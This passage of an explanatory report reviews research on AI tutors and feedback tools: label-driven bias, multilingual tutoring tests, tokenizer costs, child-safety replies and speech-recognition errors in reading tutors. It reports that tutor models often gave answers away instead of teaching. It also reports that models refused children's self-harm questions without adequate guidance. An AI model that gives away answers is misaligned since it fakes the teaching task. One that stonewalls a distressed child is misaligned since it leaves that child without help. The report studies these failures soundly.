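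The essays were real, but the researchers assigned the labels themselves and no pupil received the comments. The experiment therefore shows that the feedback changed, but not whether the change harmed anyone.

### Whether an English learner needs more grammar feedback

A teacher could reasonably defend the models. English learners are still learning the language, and many of them want to know which verb form is right. The models had been instructed to write comments that would "best address the student's needs", so a model that was told a pupil was an English learner and ignored it would arguably have failed at the task. Julie Washington and Mark Seidenberg argue for teaching children the school variety, which also implies that withholding language feedback can be a disservice. On this view, the more worrying result is that pupils labelled Black received more praise and less correction.

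The defence is weaker than it looks because the essays were the same with and without the label. If a pupil wrote "he go" three times, the model received all three errors either way. The label also had the same kind of effect on essays by pupils who were not English learners. It could still be a reason to explain an error differently, since an English learner who leaves off an ending may not know the rule, while a native speaker may have typed in a hurry.

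Extra grammar comments may also replace comments on argument. Suppose a tool writes ten comments on a draft, three on language and seven on argument, and the label changes the split to six and four. The pupil then gets less help with the reasoning that the assignment was meant to teach. If the tool instead kept the seven comments on argument and added three on language, this concern would mostly disappear, unless thirteen comments are more than a pupil can use. Tan and colleagues measured the proportions of words, which can't distinguish between these two cases.

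Teachers could partly answer the question by checking each existing grammar comment against the essay and recording whether it points to a real error, and whether the feedback given without the label missed that error. If the label mostly helped the models find real errors, the defence would be much stronger. If it mostly produced reminders about rules the pupil had followed, the feedback would be hard to describe as personal help.

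Whether pupils learn more is a separate question that would take a trial to answer. A school could randomly assign English learners to use a tool with or without the label when writing and revising for a term. Pupils would then write a new essay without help, and markers who did not know which tool each pupil had used would score the language and the argument separately. A third group could use the tool without the label but with instructions to explain every language error in the draft. If that group improved as much as the labelled one, the tool would not need the label. If the labelled group improved in grammar but fell behind in argument, teachers would have to decide whether the lesson was meant to teach grammar or argument.

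## Whether AI tutors teach as well in other languages

AI models handle English best, and a child whose lessons are in Telugu or Swahili depends on the model's command of that language for every explanation. In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, most recognised pupils' mistakes almost as well in other languages as in English, but in some languages they were much worse at tutoring in conversation. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap for languages with plenty of written text, though there is less evidence of this for African and South American languages.

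### Training text counts for more than speakers

A language model learns a language from written examples. To explain fractions in Telugu, it needs training text that includes the Telugu words for "numerator" and "denominator", and preferably teachers' explanations of them in Telugu. A large number of speakers helps only if they have written such text and put it where developers can collect it.

Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, gives a rough idea of how much text developers have for each language. Gupta and colleagues list these shares for the seven languages they tested. The last column shows the average score of six models on three teaching tasks:

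| Language | Speakers | Share of Common Crawl | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 million | 42.8% | 70.9% |
| Hindi | 609 million | 0.20% | 63.1% |
| Arabic | 411 million | 0.68% | 67.4% |
| Farsi | 127 million | 0.74% | 66.2% |
| Telugu | 96 million | 0.02% | 49.7% |
| Ukrainian | 39 million | 0.62% | 67.8% |
| Czech | 12 million | 0.10% | 55.3% |

English has about 16 times as many speakers as Telugu but roughly 2,000 times as much text. Ukrainian has fewer than half as many speakers as Telugu and 31 times as much text, and the models did far better in it. They also did better in Ukrainian than in Hindi, which has 15 times as many speakers. (The Czech share may be a misprint. The paper calls Czech a medium-resource language but gives it half of Hindi's share, and the same row credits it with 566 million Wikipedia articles, about 80 times as many as English.)

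Scores fall much less steeply than the amount of text in a language, because models can apply what they learned in one language to another. A model that learned about fractions mostly in English needs only enough Telugu to understand the question. Explaining fractions to a confused child in Telugu requires much more Telugu, which is probably one reason the results differ so much between tasks.

### Four teaching tasks

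Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Command-A. The tasks were:

- **Spotting a misconception.** The model sees a multiple-choice maths question, a pupil's wrong answer and four possible misconceptions, and picks the one behind the answer.
- **Choosing feedback.** The model picks, from four comments, the one that a teacher wrote for that wrong answer.
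- **Tutoring.** The model talks with a simulated student, played by a weaker language model, and tries to lead it to the right answer without revealing it.
- **Grading translations.** The model marks a translated sentence from 1 to 5, and also a copy in which a random word replaces one of the words. It succeeds if it gives the spoiled copy a lower mark. In one Czech example, the copy of "It is a kind of tomato" begins with the word for "mother".

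The researchers gave the models their instructions in English and, for every task except tutoring, also in the target language. English instructions usually worked better, so the averages here, calculated from the six models' scores, come from those runs:

| Language | Spotting a misconception | Choosing feedback | Tutoring | Grading translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5% | 41.3% | 80.7% | – |
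| Hindi | 92.4% | 35.5% | 73.6% | 82.6% |
| Arabic | 92.2% | 34.9% | 75.4% | 98.5% |
| Farsi | 92.4% | 34.4% | 69.4% | 95.0% |
| Telugu | 89.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% | 53.0% |
| Ukrainian | 94.4% | 35.8% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Czech | 94.6% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 98.4% |

The models spotted misconceptions almost equally well in every language. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time in English and 95.2% in Telugu. But the task was easy, because the researchers drew the three wrong options at random from misconceptions about any topic. When a pupil gives 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4, "confuses factors and multiples" is easy to pick out from options about expanding brackets and rounding. A model could often choose correctly by understanding only the topic of the question, so these similar scores do not show that a model can diagnose a Telugu-speaking child's mistake without a list of options.

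Models struggled to choose the right feedback in every language. They often picked the comment written for the correct answer, reasoning that it would give the pupil the most information. Errors in the marking may also have lowered the scores. In the paper's example, six pencils cost £1.50 and a pupil says that three cost 25p. One comment explains that 25p is the price of a single pencil, but the paper labels a different comment, about halving £1.50 wrongly, as the right choice. If the full data set contains more labels like this, the models' true scores are higher than reported.

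Telugu also stands out in grading translations, where Command-A scored only 25%, although random marking would score about 40%. The low score suggests that Command-A often failed to detect the wrong word, because a model can score below chance on this task by giving both versions the same mark. Command-A's developer does not list Telugu as a supported language.

### How GPT-4o's tutoring score fell

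GPT-4o was the best model overall, but its tutoring score fell from 94.7% in English to 50.1% in Telugu and 43.8% in Czech. The score combines how often the simulated student reached the right answer with an adjusted success rate, which leaves out conversations in which the tutor gave the answer away first.

| GPT-4o as tutor | English | Telugu | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reached the answer | 96.0% | 77.5% | 65.5% |
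| Tutor gave the answer away | 2.5% | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Adjusted success | 93.5% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Tutoring score | 94.7% | 50.1% | 43.8% |

For Telugu, adjusted success is 77.5 − 40.5 = 37.0%. The tutoring score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

2 × 77.5 × 37.0 / (77.5 + 37.0) = 50.1%

An ordinary average of the two Telugu success rates would be 57.3%. Each language had 200 conversations, and the Telugu student reached the answer in 155 of them, but in only 74 without GPT-4o giving it away. In English it did so in 187. Most of the fall therefore came from GPT-4o supplying the answer instead of teaching. Counting only correct final answers would miss most of this problem.

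The best tutor in English was not the best in Telugu or Czech. Llama scored highest in English, at 97.0%, but scored 44.1% in Czech. Gemini scored highest in Czech (70.2%) and Telugu (58.9%) because it rarely gave the answer away. Claude scored only 22.1% even in English, where it gave the answer away in 84% of conversations, so its low scores in the other languages are weak evidence that language affected its teaching.

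Lack of training text doesn't fully explain the Czech results, because the models spotted misconceptions nearly as well in Czech as in English and graded Czech translations almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues read the Czech conversations and found that the models switched between formal and informal speech often enough to be distracting. They also point out that people in Czech classrooms speak in a particular way, which probably seldom appears on the internet. A language can have plenty of news and encyclopedia articles online but little text that shows how a teacher talks to a child.

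### Translated questions and simulated students

The researchers machine-translated the material for three of the tasks, and some of the translations were poor. In Hindi, "round", as in rounding a number, became "circle", and a mathematical "property" became a possession. In Arabic, the word used for a graph that "travels" suggested taking a trip. A model could fail a question because it was badly translated. This may have affected the grading task in Telugu most, because the translations there were the weakest and a badly translated original might deserve the same low mark as its spoiled copy.

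Gupta and colleagues reply that if at least one model does well on a task in a language, the translations were probably good enough. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the misconception questions in Telugu, which supports this for that task. Bad translation of the maths problems also can't explain the fall in tutoring performance, because the problems stayed in English and only the opening messages were in the target language.

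The simulated student is a bigger problem for the tutoring results. It was told to defend its wrong answer until the tutor gave it several good reasons to change. If it understood little Telugu, it might have ignored good explanations until the tutor gave up and supplied the answer. That could lower every tutor's score, but it can't easily explain why Gemini scored 58.9% in Telugu and Mistral 2.9% with the same kind of student. The differences between tutors are therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores, which may be a poor guide to what a Telugu-speaking child would experience. Newer models have since replaced all six.

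### Hints in English or in the pupil's language

A tutor that is weak in Telugu could give its hints in English. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 11 languages, again with language models as students. Human translators prepared the 250 maths problems in each language, which avoids one weakness of the tests above. When the student model got a problem wrong, a tutor model gave it one hint and the student tried again. There were 352 combinations of two tutors, two students, two languages of instruction for the student, four kinds of hint and 11 languages.

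The researchers measured the relative gain in accuracy:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before × 100

These are the average gains in the four low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, with the larger tutor model:

| Hint | Student instructed in its own language | Student instructed in English |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 19.9% | 40.5% |
| Written in English, then machine-translated | 11.8% | 11.1% |
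| Written in the student's language, on English instructions | 11.5% | 28.3% |
| Written in the student's language, on instructions in that language | 17.7% | 12.3% |

English hints worked best on average, but one of the two student models, Mistral-7B, gained more from hints in the student's language when its instructions were in that language too. In the seven high-resource languages, the kind of hint made little difference, with average gains between 6.6% and 8.4%.

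The first two rows show why this isn't a reason to give children hints in English. Translating the same hints cut the gain from 40.5% to 11.1% for student models instructed in English. The translations were generally good, except in Telugu, so the models probably understood English better than the language they were supposed to speak. A nine-year-old in Hyderabad who speaks Telugu at home and knows a little English understands Telugu better.

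The large percentage gains in low-resource languages don't show that the tutor taught better in Swahili than in French, because the same improvement is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. A student that goes from 10 correct answers in 100 to 14 has gained 40%, while one that goes from 80 to 86 has gained 7.5%, even though its number of correct answers rose by more.

One result does agree with the tutoring conversations. The larger tutor revealed the answer more often in low-resource languages (1.3 to 2.2% of hints) than in the others (at most 0.8%). The smaller tutor did so in up to 8.3% of hints in low-resource languages. These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's 40.5% in the conversations, probably because a single hint offers fewer chances to give the answer away.

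### Why some languages cost more to serve

A tutor that taught equally well in every language could still be slower and more expensive in some, because the same content can take more tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, learns them from a sample of writing in which English usually dominates. It may store a common English word as a single token but break a Telugu word with the same meaning into many, sometimes one for each character.

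Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. They divided the total for each language by the total for the English versions, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many tokens for the same content:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
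| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The ratio has three effects on a tutor:

- Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so at the same price per token, a lesson in Odia on GPT-4o costs about five times as much as one in English.
- A model writes its reply one token after another. If a reply takes 4 seconds in English, the same reply would take about 8 seconds in Telugu and 20 in Odia.
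- A model can hold only a fixed number of tokens at once, so in a long conversation it loses track of the child's earlier answers sooner.

The last column of the table shows that these penalties depend mostly on the tokenizer, not on the language. The Indian company Sarvam built its models for Indian languages, and its tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for Odia and Santali. The choice of model can also affect the bill more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that 100,000 short customer-service chats would cost about 57,000 rupees in English on GPT-4o and 284,000 in Odia. On Sarvam 105B, the Odia chats would cost about 5,100 rupees. They did not compare the quality of the answers, so this doesn't show that Sarvam's model would be the better buy for a school.

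African languages carry a similar penalty. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 of them and reports a median ratio to English of 1.88 tokens per word on GPT-5's tokenizer, and 7.4 for Amharic. None of the tokenizers removed the penalty. But languages such as Amharic and Zulu often pack into one word what English spreads over several, so comparing tokens per word rather than per sentence probably overstates how many extra tokens they need.

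Models also tend to give worse answers in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites research that found this pattern across 16 African languages. A shortage of training text would produce both problems, so the splitting may not be the cause of the worse answers. A company that improved only its tokenizer might therefore make a Telugu tutor faster and cheaper without improving its teaching.

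### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The best evidence found on newer models comes from translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated text through sequences of languages and back, then scored the quality of the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on the high-resource sequences and 89.9 on a middle group that included South Asian languages. Its score fell to 75.4 on African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7.

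This suggests that the best models now handle the larger South Asian languages nearly as well as European ones, and that results for African and South American languages depend heavily on which model a developer picks. But this is only indirect evidence about teaching. GPT-4o graded Czech translations almost perfectly in the earlier tests and was still a poor tutor in Czech.

There is less direct evidence about teaching. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project to build language tutors for low-resource African languages, describes using language models for this purpose as largely unexplored. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) finds that models repeatedly did better in high-resource languages on earlier tests, including tests of knowledge for teaching. But those tests differ too much in design to show how large the advantage is or how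 fast it is shrinking.

So the gap has probably narrowed for Hindi and perhaps for Telugu, at least in the strongest models. For most African and indigenous languages, a developer should assume a large gap remains until a test shows otherwise. The models in the translation test date from early 2026 or before, and the strongest current models may do better. But updates don't always help every language. GPT-4o's tokenizer cut the Telugu ratio from 8.32 to 1.94 but made the ratio slightly worse for Santali, an indigenous language of eastern India.

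### Answers that are unsafe for a child

Children ask tutors about more than schoolwork. A child might ask whether it is all right to lie to make a friend happy, or mention being bullied or wanting to hurt themselves. The tutor's reply has to be safe, kind and simple enough to follow, and sometimes the tutor has to refer the child to an adult who can help.

For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions like those children aged 7 to 11 ask and gave them to 13 models in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and sensible limits. Replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than replies in the other three languages, while replies in Hindi did not differ significantly from those in English. Small models scored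 especially poorly in Urdu. Several stronger models did at least as well in other languages as in English.

The models often handled distress badly even in English. In 84% of the English replies to questions about self-harm, they refused to discuss the subject and did not give the child adequate guidance. An ordinary safety test might pass such a reply because it contains nothing harmful, even though it leaves a child in trouble without enough help. The lower Urdu scores don't by themselves show that models miss distress more often in Urdu, because each score also covers qualities such as simple wording.

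There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison between languages. First, the scores come from a single AI judge, which Arif and colleagues did not check directly against experts' scores. If the judge was less reliable in Urdu, some of the difference could be the judge's error. Second, neither the questions nor the instructions told the models that they were talking to a child, as the instructions for a school tutor normally would. In a separate English test, stating the child's age raised every model's score from between 2.7 and 3.3 to above 3.8. The study did not test whether this would help as much in Urdu.

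General safety tests that are not specific to children show a similar split between strong and weak models. *BabelSafe* (2026) cites earlier research that linked scarce language resources to more unsafe answers. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores both in English and across a set of four languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

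Those drops understate the gap between English and the other languages, because the combined score covers all four languages, including English. If each language counts equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3, or 0.49, in the other three, 0.16 below its English score.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small, freely available model in English and five other languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but some in every other language, though the samples were too small to rank the languages. The result matters for schools with little money or a poor internet connection, which have the most reason to choose small models because these are cheap and can run offline. Many pupils at these schools speak languages in which such models are less safe than in English.

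## Whether a less accurate tutor helps or harms a child

A school with little money may have to choose between a flawed tutor and none, so it matters whether the flawed one leaves a child better off. Researchers have often measured the errors that software makes with children, but have hardly ever measured how those errors affect what the children learn. Studies of tutors that listen to children speak mostly find small average gains, but provide little evidence about the children whose speech the software handles badly.

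### How an error reaches a child

An AI tutor might wrongly correct a seven-year-old who reads "cold" as "coal", which is correct in her dialect. In the kindergarten test of the SoapBox engine, the software rejected 19% of correctly read words even at its most lenient setting. The effect on the child's learning has to be inferred. The tutor may make her practise a word she already knows, and if each unnecessary correction takes 15 seconds, eight of them use up two minutes of a 20-minute session. No study seems to have timed this in real lessons.

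Recognition errors can also put a child on the wrong reading level. The Reading Tutor, research software from Carnegie Mellon University that later became Amira, chose texts based on fluency, measured as the number of words per minute its recogniser picked up. Reeder, Shapiro and colleagues (2015), in *Speech Recognition Software Contributes to Reading Development for Young Learners of English*, warn that this measure may have been too low at first, while the software was still learning each child's voice. The software could therefore have chosen books that were too easy, but the researchers did not count how many children this affected.

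A tutor can also make the opposite error and miss a real difficulty. Henkel and colleagues noticed this in their recordings of Ghanaian students. When one student stumbled and said "he locked, he looked", Whisper wrote only "he looked". An older model, wav2vec 2.0, kept the stumble, but it wrote "Russian" when the student said "rushing" in a Ghanaian accent, which makes a correct reading look like a mistake. Nobody has shown that a student went without help because a model missed a mistake. A few misses may even be useful during practice, since Reeder and colleagues point out that a tutor that lets some mistakes pass interrupts the reader less.

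The evidence on confidence comes mostly from adults. Of the 215 adults whom Liang and Wassink surveyed, 27% said that voice technology made them self-conscious about their speech, and half said they stopped using it when it failed. A child in a lesson may not be able to stop. NWEA's *How AI tutors can lower the stakes for emerging and multilingual readers* describes a University of Chicago study in which children showed less anxiety when they read aloud to a robot than to an adult. That finding favours software, but it isn't evidence of how children feel about a listener that keeps misunderstanding them.

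Finally, a wrong score can mislead a teacher. In Tech & Learning's *AI Reading Tutors Are Already in Schools*, Jeremy Roschelle of the nonprofit Digital Promise says teachers tell him about English learners whose speech they can understand but the software can't recognize. A teacher who sees only a results page, and never hears the child, wouldn't know to ignore the score. It is unknown how often this leads to a bad decision.

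### When a score decides who gets help

An error in a practice session may waste a few minutes of a child's time, but an error in a reading screener can affect whether the child gets extra teaching for a year.

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 children take the same screener, and 200 children in each group are at risk of reading difficulty. The screener flags 80% of the at-risk children in each group. A false alarm is a child the screener flags who is not at risk.

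| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 10% of 800 | 15% of 800 |
| Children wrongly flagged | 80 | 120 |
| At-risk children flagged | 160 | 160 |
| All children flagged | 240 | 280 |
| Share of flagged children who are at risk | 67% | 57% |

The screener wrongly flags 40 more children in group B than in group A. A teacher could clear most of them by listening to every flagged child before anyone acts on the result. At ten minutes each, that would take 40 hours for group A and 47 for group B.

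Without that check, the false alarms also hurt children who do need help. Suppose each group has 200 places in a reading programme, and the school draws lots among the flagged children. About 133 at-risk children in group A would get a place, but only 114 in group B.

Misses are harder to correct because teachers have less reason to recheck a child who passed. The screener misses 40 at-risk children in each group. If it were too lenient with group B's misreadings and caught only 70% of the at-risk children there, it would miss 60 in that group.

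Those children could lose a lot. Hanson and Bates (2025) ran a randomised trial of human tutoring, in groups of one to three, for adolescent English learners with low literacy. Tutoring raised their English reading scores by 0.35 standard deviations compared with teacher-led lessons from the same curriculum. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.35 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.)

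No study seems to have followed children whom a screener misjudged because of their accent or dialect, so the harm in this example is calculated from error rates rather than observed.

### Human listeners as the alternative

People misjudge dialect too. It was a teacher who kept correcting Joey's "skreet", and in earlier experiments human markers were slightly more biased than GPT-4 against essays with features of African American English. A good examiner who knows how a child speaks may well be fairer than any software, but many schools don't have one.

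Henkel and colleagues tested how closely free software could match human scoring in that situation. They used 60 classroom recordings of Ghanaian students, most of whom spoke English as a second or third language. Whisper's word error rate was 13.5%, compared with 10.2% on 45 recordings of American children. The gap is small, but the Americans were roughly 8 to 12 years old and the Ghanaians 13 to 18. Older voices are usually easier to recognise, so the comparison may understate the effect of accent. Classroom noise in Ghana may instead have made that effect look larger.

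The team then scored reading fluency by hand and by software, using the same formula:

words correct per minute = (words in the text − errors) × 60 / seconds taken

The average score was 113 by hand and 110 by software. The two scores for the same student differed by 5 on average, and the correlation between the hand and software scores was 0.96.

The correlation is less impressive than it seems, because both scores use the length of the same recording. If three students read a 100-word text in 40, 60 and 100 seconds with 4, 10 and 15 errors, their true scores would be 144, 90 and 51 correct words per minute. Software that never detected an error would give them 150, 100 and 60, and those scores would still have a correlation above 0.99 with the true ones. The average difference of 5 words is better evidence. It is small enough for the scores to be useful for following a class, although it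 could change the result for a student near a cut-off.

The study can't show whether people or software treated the Ghanaian accent more fairly. Henkel and colleagues treated the human scores as correct and reported no second set to check them against. They also selected recordings partly for their sound quality. Later work has adapted models to local languages, as Dembele and colleagues did for Bambara, but no published trial seems to have tested whether students in Ghana learn more when their teachers receive automated scores.

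A person who has time to read with a child may teach some things better than an AI tutor. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) describes a comparison from China in which kindergarteners had better listening comprehension after reading with a parent than with an AI chatbot. In Vancouver, Reeder and colleagues compared 11 native English speakers who used the Reading Tutor with 10 who read with volunteers. The children who read with volunteers gained more in understanding words, but there was no clear difference on the other three reading measures. However, the volunteers spent at least 30 minutes a day with each child, compared with 20 for the software. Human help also costs money, and the tutoring that Hanson and Bates studied cost the district $665 per learner for about ten hours.

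### What learning trials show

The most direct test with English learners is old and small. Reeder and colleagues studied 36 children in grades 2 to 7 at a Vancouver school in a poor, multilingual neighbourhood. All had ordinary lessons and support from a specialist teacher. Half also used the Reading Tutor for 20 minutes a day from October to February, and then the groups swapped.

According to the software's own records, the children advanced by about a year's reading level in three and a half months. But those records had no comparison group and depended on a recogniser that was still adapting to the children. On DIBELS, an outside reading test, all the children improved over the year. Those using the software gained slightly more in the autumn, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they showed no sign of an advantage in the spring.

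Reeder and colleagues call the autumn advantage very small, with an effect size of 0.043. That number appears to be the share of the variation in children's gains that the software explains. On the scale most trials use, it would be about 0.4 standard deviations of those gains, a worthwhile benefit if real. But with only 18 children in each group, the plausible range runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so the result is consistent with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit. Teachers also assigned the groups to fit the timetable, and anything the first group learned from the software would have carried over into the spring.

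The researchers suspect that good teaching left the software little to add. They contrast their result with an earlier study of 34 Spanish-speaking pupils near Chicago, who gained more fluency from the Reading Tutor than from silent reading. This contrast fits the argument for access, since a flawed tutor should help most where the alternative is weak, but two small studies can't establish it. Evidence for ESSA, a site that reviews school programmes, describes a trial that found a larger benefit over silent reading, of 0.64 standard deviations. Most pupils at the trial's two suburban schools were white, and the site's summary gives no results by accent or home language.

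An earlier Vancouver study compared 77 children who spoke Hindi or Urdu, Mandarin, Spanish or English at home. All four groups improved over ten weeks. The Spanish speakers seemed to gain least, but the researchers attributed this to disrupted schooling, because most of these children were recent refugee claimants. Only the English speakers had a comparison group, so the study doesn't show how much of the other children's progress came from the software.

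No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported results by dialect or English learner status. The closest substitute is a company study, Boden (2025), in *Amira Learning in Texas*, which compared pupils who used Amira for at least 30 minutes a week with those who used it for less than 10. It reports growth on the state reading test in points:

| Pupils | Growth with low use | Growth with very high use | Difference |
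|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 89 | 17 |
| Black | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Hispanic | 79 | 93 | 14 |
| Emergent bilingual (English learners) | 92 | 104 | 12 |

Heavier use of Amira went with more growth in every group, which is encouraging. But nobody assigned pupils to use it more or less, and the heavy users may have had keener teachers or more motivation. The difference in growth between heavier and lighter users was 5 points smaller for English learners, but that could easily be chance, because the overall estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points and the estimate for a smaller group will be less certain.

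Two larger studies compared users with similar non-users. *Using Amira to Increase Performance on DIBELS Reading Outcomes* (Jeans, 2025), another company study, covered 15,424 Texas pupils, nearly half of them English learners. Amira users finished ahead by 0.26 standard deviations in kindergarten and 0.06 in first grade. About 77% of the users attended schools in a reform programme that included intensive coaching for teachers, compared with about a fifth of the non-users, so some of the benefit may come from the reforms. The study adjusts for English learner status but gives no separate result for English learners.

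*Amira Learning in Louisiana Public Schools* (Shah, Scanlan and Wall, 2025), a study that Amira Learning commissioned, covered 79,084 pupils and found gains of around 0.1 standard deviations in the youngest grades. It reports results by grade but not by language. In a US government review with the same title (2026), the What Works Clearinghouse accepted the study's design with reservations and noted that only 5 to 19% of users, depending on the grade, reached the recommended 20 minutes a week.

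A tutor can't help a child who doesn't use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 355 pupils who had scheduled time on an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of those working without a human helper never used it. Adding a helper raised use by only one to four minutes a week and did not improve reading. The Utah Education Policy Center (2025) found that multilingual and Hispanic pupils in the state spent less time on early reading software than their peers. Poor speech recognition might put some children off, but low use might also result from a shortage of devices or less time in the timetable, and these figures can't separate the causes.

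Even a good randomised trial may be too small to compare groups. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI science tutor called Medly with English secondary pupils, 644 of whom took the final test. Medly raised scores by 2.6 marks out of 35. The benefit was 0.28 standard deviations for poorer pupils and 0.35 for the rest, but the margin of error on the difference ran from −2.3 to 3.4 marks, a range wider than the overall benefit. A comparison by accent or home language would often involve even smaller groups.

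No trial of an AI tutor in a low-income country seems to report results by home language either. One possible source of such results is a Nigerian trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 759 secondary pupils to practise English with a chatbot or go without. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey that includes this trial, also describes a Turkish trial with 839 high school pupils learning maths. Pupils given plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations below them on an exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils given a version instructed to act as a tutor scored only 0.01 standard deviations below those without AI.

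This result is evidence against the claim that any tutor is better than none. With simulated students, GPT-4o gave the answer away far more often in Telugu than in English. If giving answers away caused the loss in Turkey, the same product could help an English-speaking child and harm a Telugu-speaking one, though nobody has tested this with children.

Two studies in progress should add evidence. *Can AI Tutors Teach Struggling Readers?* (2026) registers a World Bank trial in Colombian secondary schools that runs until January 2027. Boston University's *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* is recruiting English-speaking American children in grades 1 to 3 and will compare the AI tutor Amira with a human tutor and with usual activities. The study is meant to show which approach suits which children, but its recruitment notice does not mention dialect or home language.

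### When every child gains and the gap widens

Suppose a tutor helps every child in a class, but some more than others. The class has two groups of equal size, A and B, that would read equally well at the end of the year without the tutor. The software handles group A's speech well and group B's badly.

| Words correct per minute | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 95 | 15 |
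| Group B | 80 | 86 | 6 |

Every child reads better with the tutor, but the tutor also creates a gap of nine words where there was none before. Such uneven gains are plausible. *AI-Assisted English Learning*, a study of 884 Korean fifth-graders, found that motivated pupils with basic skills benefited more from AI, while disadvantaged pupils with little motivation gained hardly anything.

People who call this a success compare each child with the same child without the tutor. Taking the tutor away would close the gap, but only by making both groups read worse. A parent in group B with no other help would have good reason to want the six words.

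People who call it harm point out that a child's schooling depends partly on how she ranks against her classmates. A typical child in group B reads at the class average without the tutor, but 4.5 words below it with the tutor, when the average rises to 90.5. If the teacher speeds up lessons to match, or fills the top reading group by score, she may lose more than she gained from the six extra words. The gap can also grow from year to year if better readers get harder texts and learn more from them.

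Another objection is that "no tutor" may be the wrong comparison. Suppose the same money would buy a tutor that helped children in both groups gain 11 words each. Each child in group B would then gain five fewer words with the school's chosen tutor than with the alternative. The alternative would also produce a slightly larger total gain, at 22 words instead of 21 for a pair of children, one from each group. In that case, the six words gained by each child in group B would be a poor defence of the purchase.

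Where no better tutor or human help is available, a wider gap seems a weak reason to withhold a tutor that helps every child. But the school would first need evidence that group B gains, and a class average can't provide it. If group A gained 15 words and group B lost 3, the class would still gain 6 words on average.

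## Which pronunciations and languages a tutor should accept and teach

Even if a tutor recognized every child's speech perfectly, its developer would still have to decide whether a seven-year-old who reads "cold" aloud as "col'" has read the word correctly, and whether the tutor should teach her to pronounce the final d. A similar decision comes up when a child's home language is not the language of the school.

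### Three rules for one word

In an invented example, children read "cold" aloud as "col'" 100 times. They recognised the word 80 times and took it for "coal" 20 times. The tutor could mark "col'" wrong, accept it without comment, or accept it and teach the school pronunciation in a separate lesson.

| Rule | Correct readings marked wrong | Misreadings passed | School form taught |
|---|---|---|---|
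| Mark it wrong | 80 | 0 | By correction |
| Accept it silently | 0 | 20 | No |
| Accept it and teach the school form separately | 0 | 20 | In its own lesson |

Marking it wrong catches every misreading and tells every child what the school expects. It also interrupts 80 correct readings, and the harm can go beyond lost time. Joey's teacher corrected "skreet" until he mumbled. A strict rule can also penalise a child who tries to comply. Washington and Seidenberg, in American Educator, describe a study in which African American children slowed down to make their grammar more standard, which lowered their fluency scores. If a child reads 100 words in 60 seconds with five dialect forms, she scores 95 words correct per minute under a strict rule. If she replaces all five with school forms but takes 66 seconds, she scores 91.

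If the tutor accepts a pronunciation without comment, the child keeps reading, and examiners already follow much the same rule in the DIBELS test. But the tutor then also accepts the 20 misreadings, and a child who says "col'" for "cold" gets no help with the d she will have to write.

Under the third rule, the tutor accepts the same 20 misreadings, but a later lesson on "cold" and "coal" would give those children another chance to learn the difference. That lesson would take time from other teaching, and some linguists object to the message it sends.

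### When a dialect form is also a mistake

The 80/20 split is invented because nobody can determine the true one from a recording. Labov and Baker (2010), in *What is a reading error?*, found an indirect way to estimate how often an apparent dialect form is really a misreading. They reasoned that a child who misreads a word loses the sense of the sentence, and so makes more errors in the words that follow. They had 627 struggling readers in grades 2 to 4 read a story aloud, and counted the errors between each word of interest and the end of its clause. Clear misreadings, such as "boat" for "blood", tended to be followed by more errors than correct readings were, and only 17 children showed the opposite pattern.

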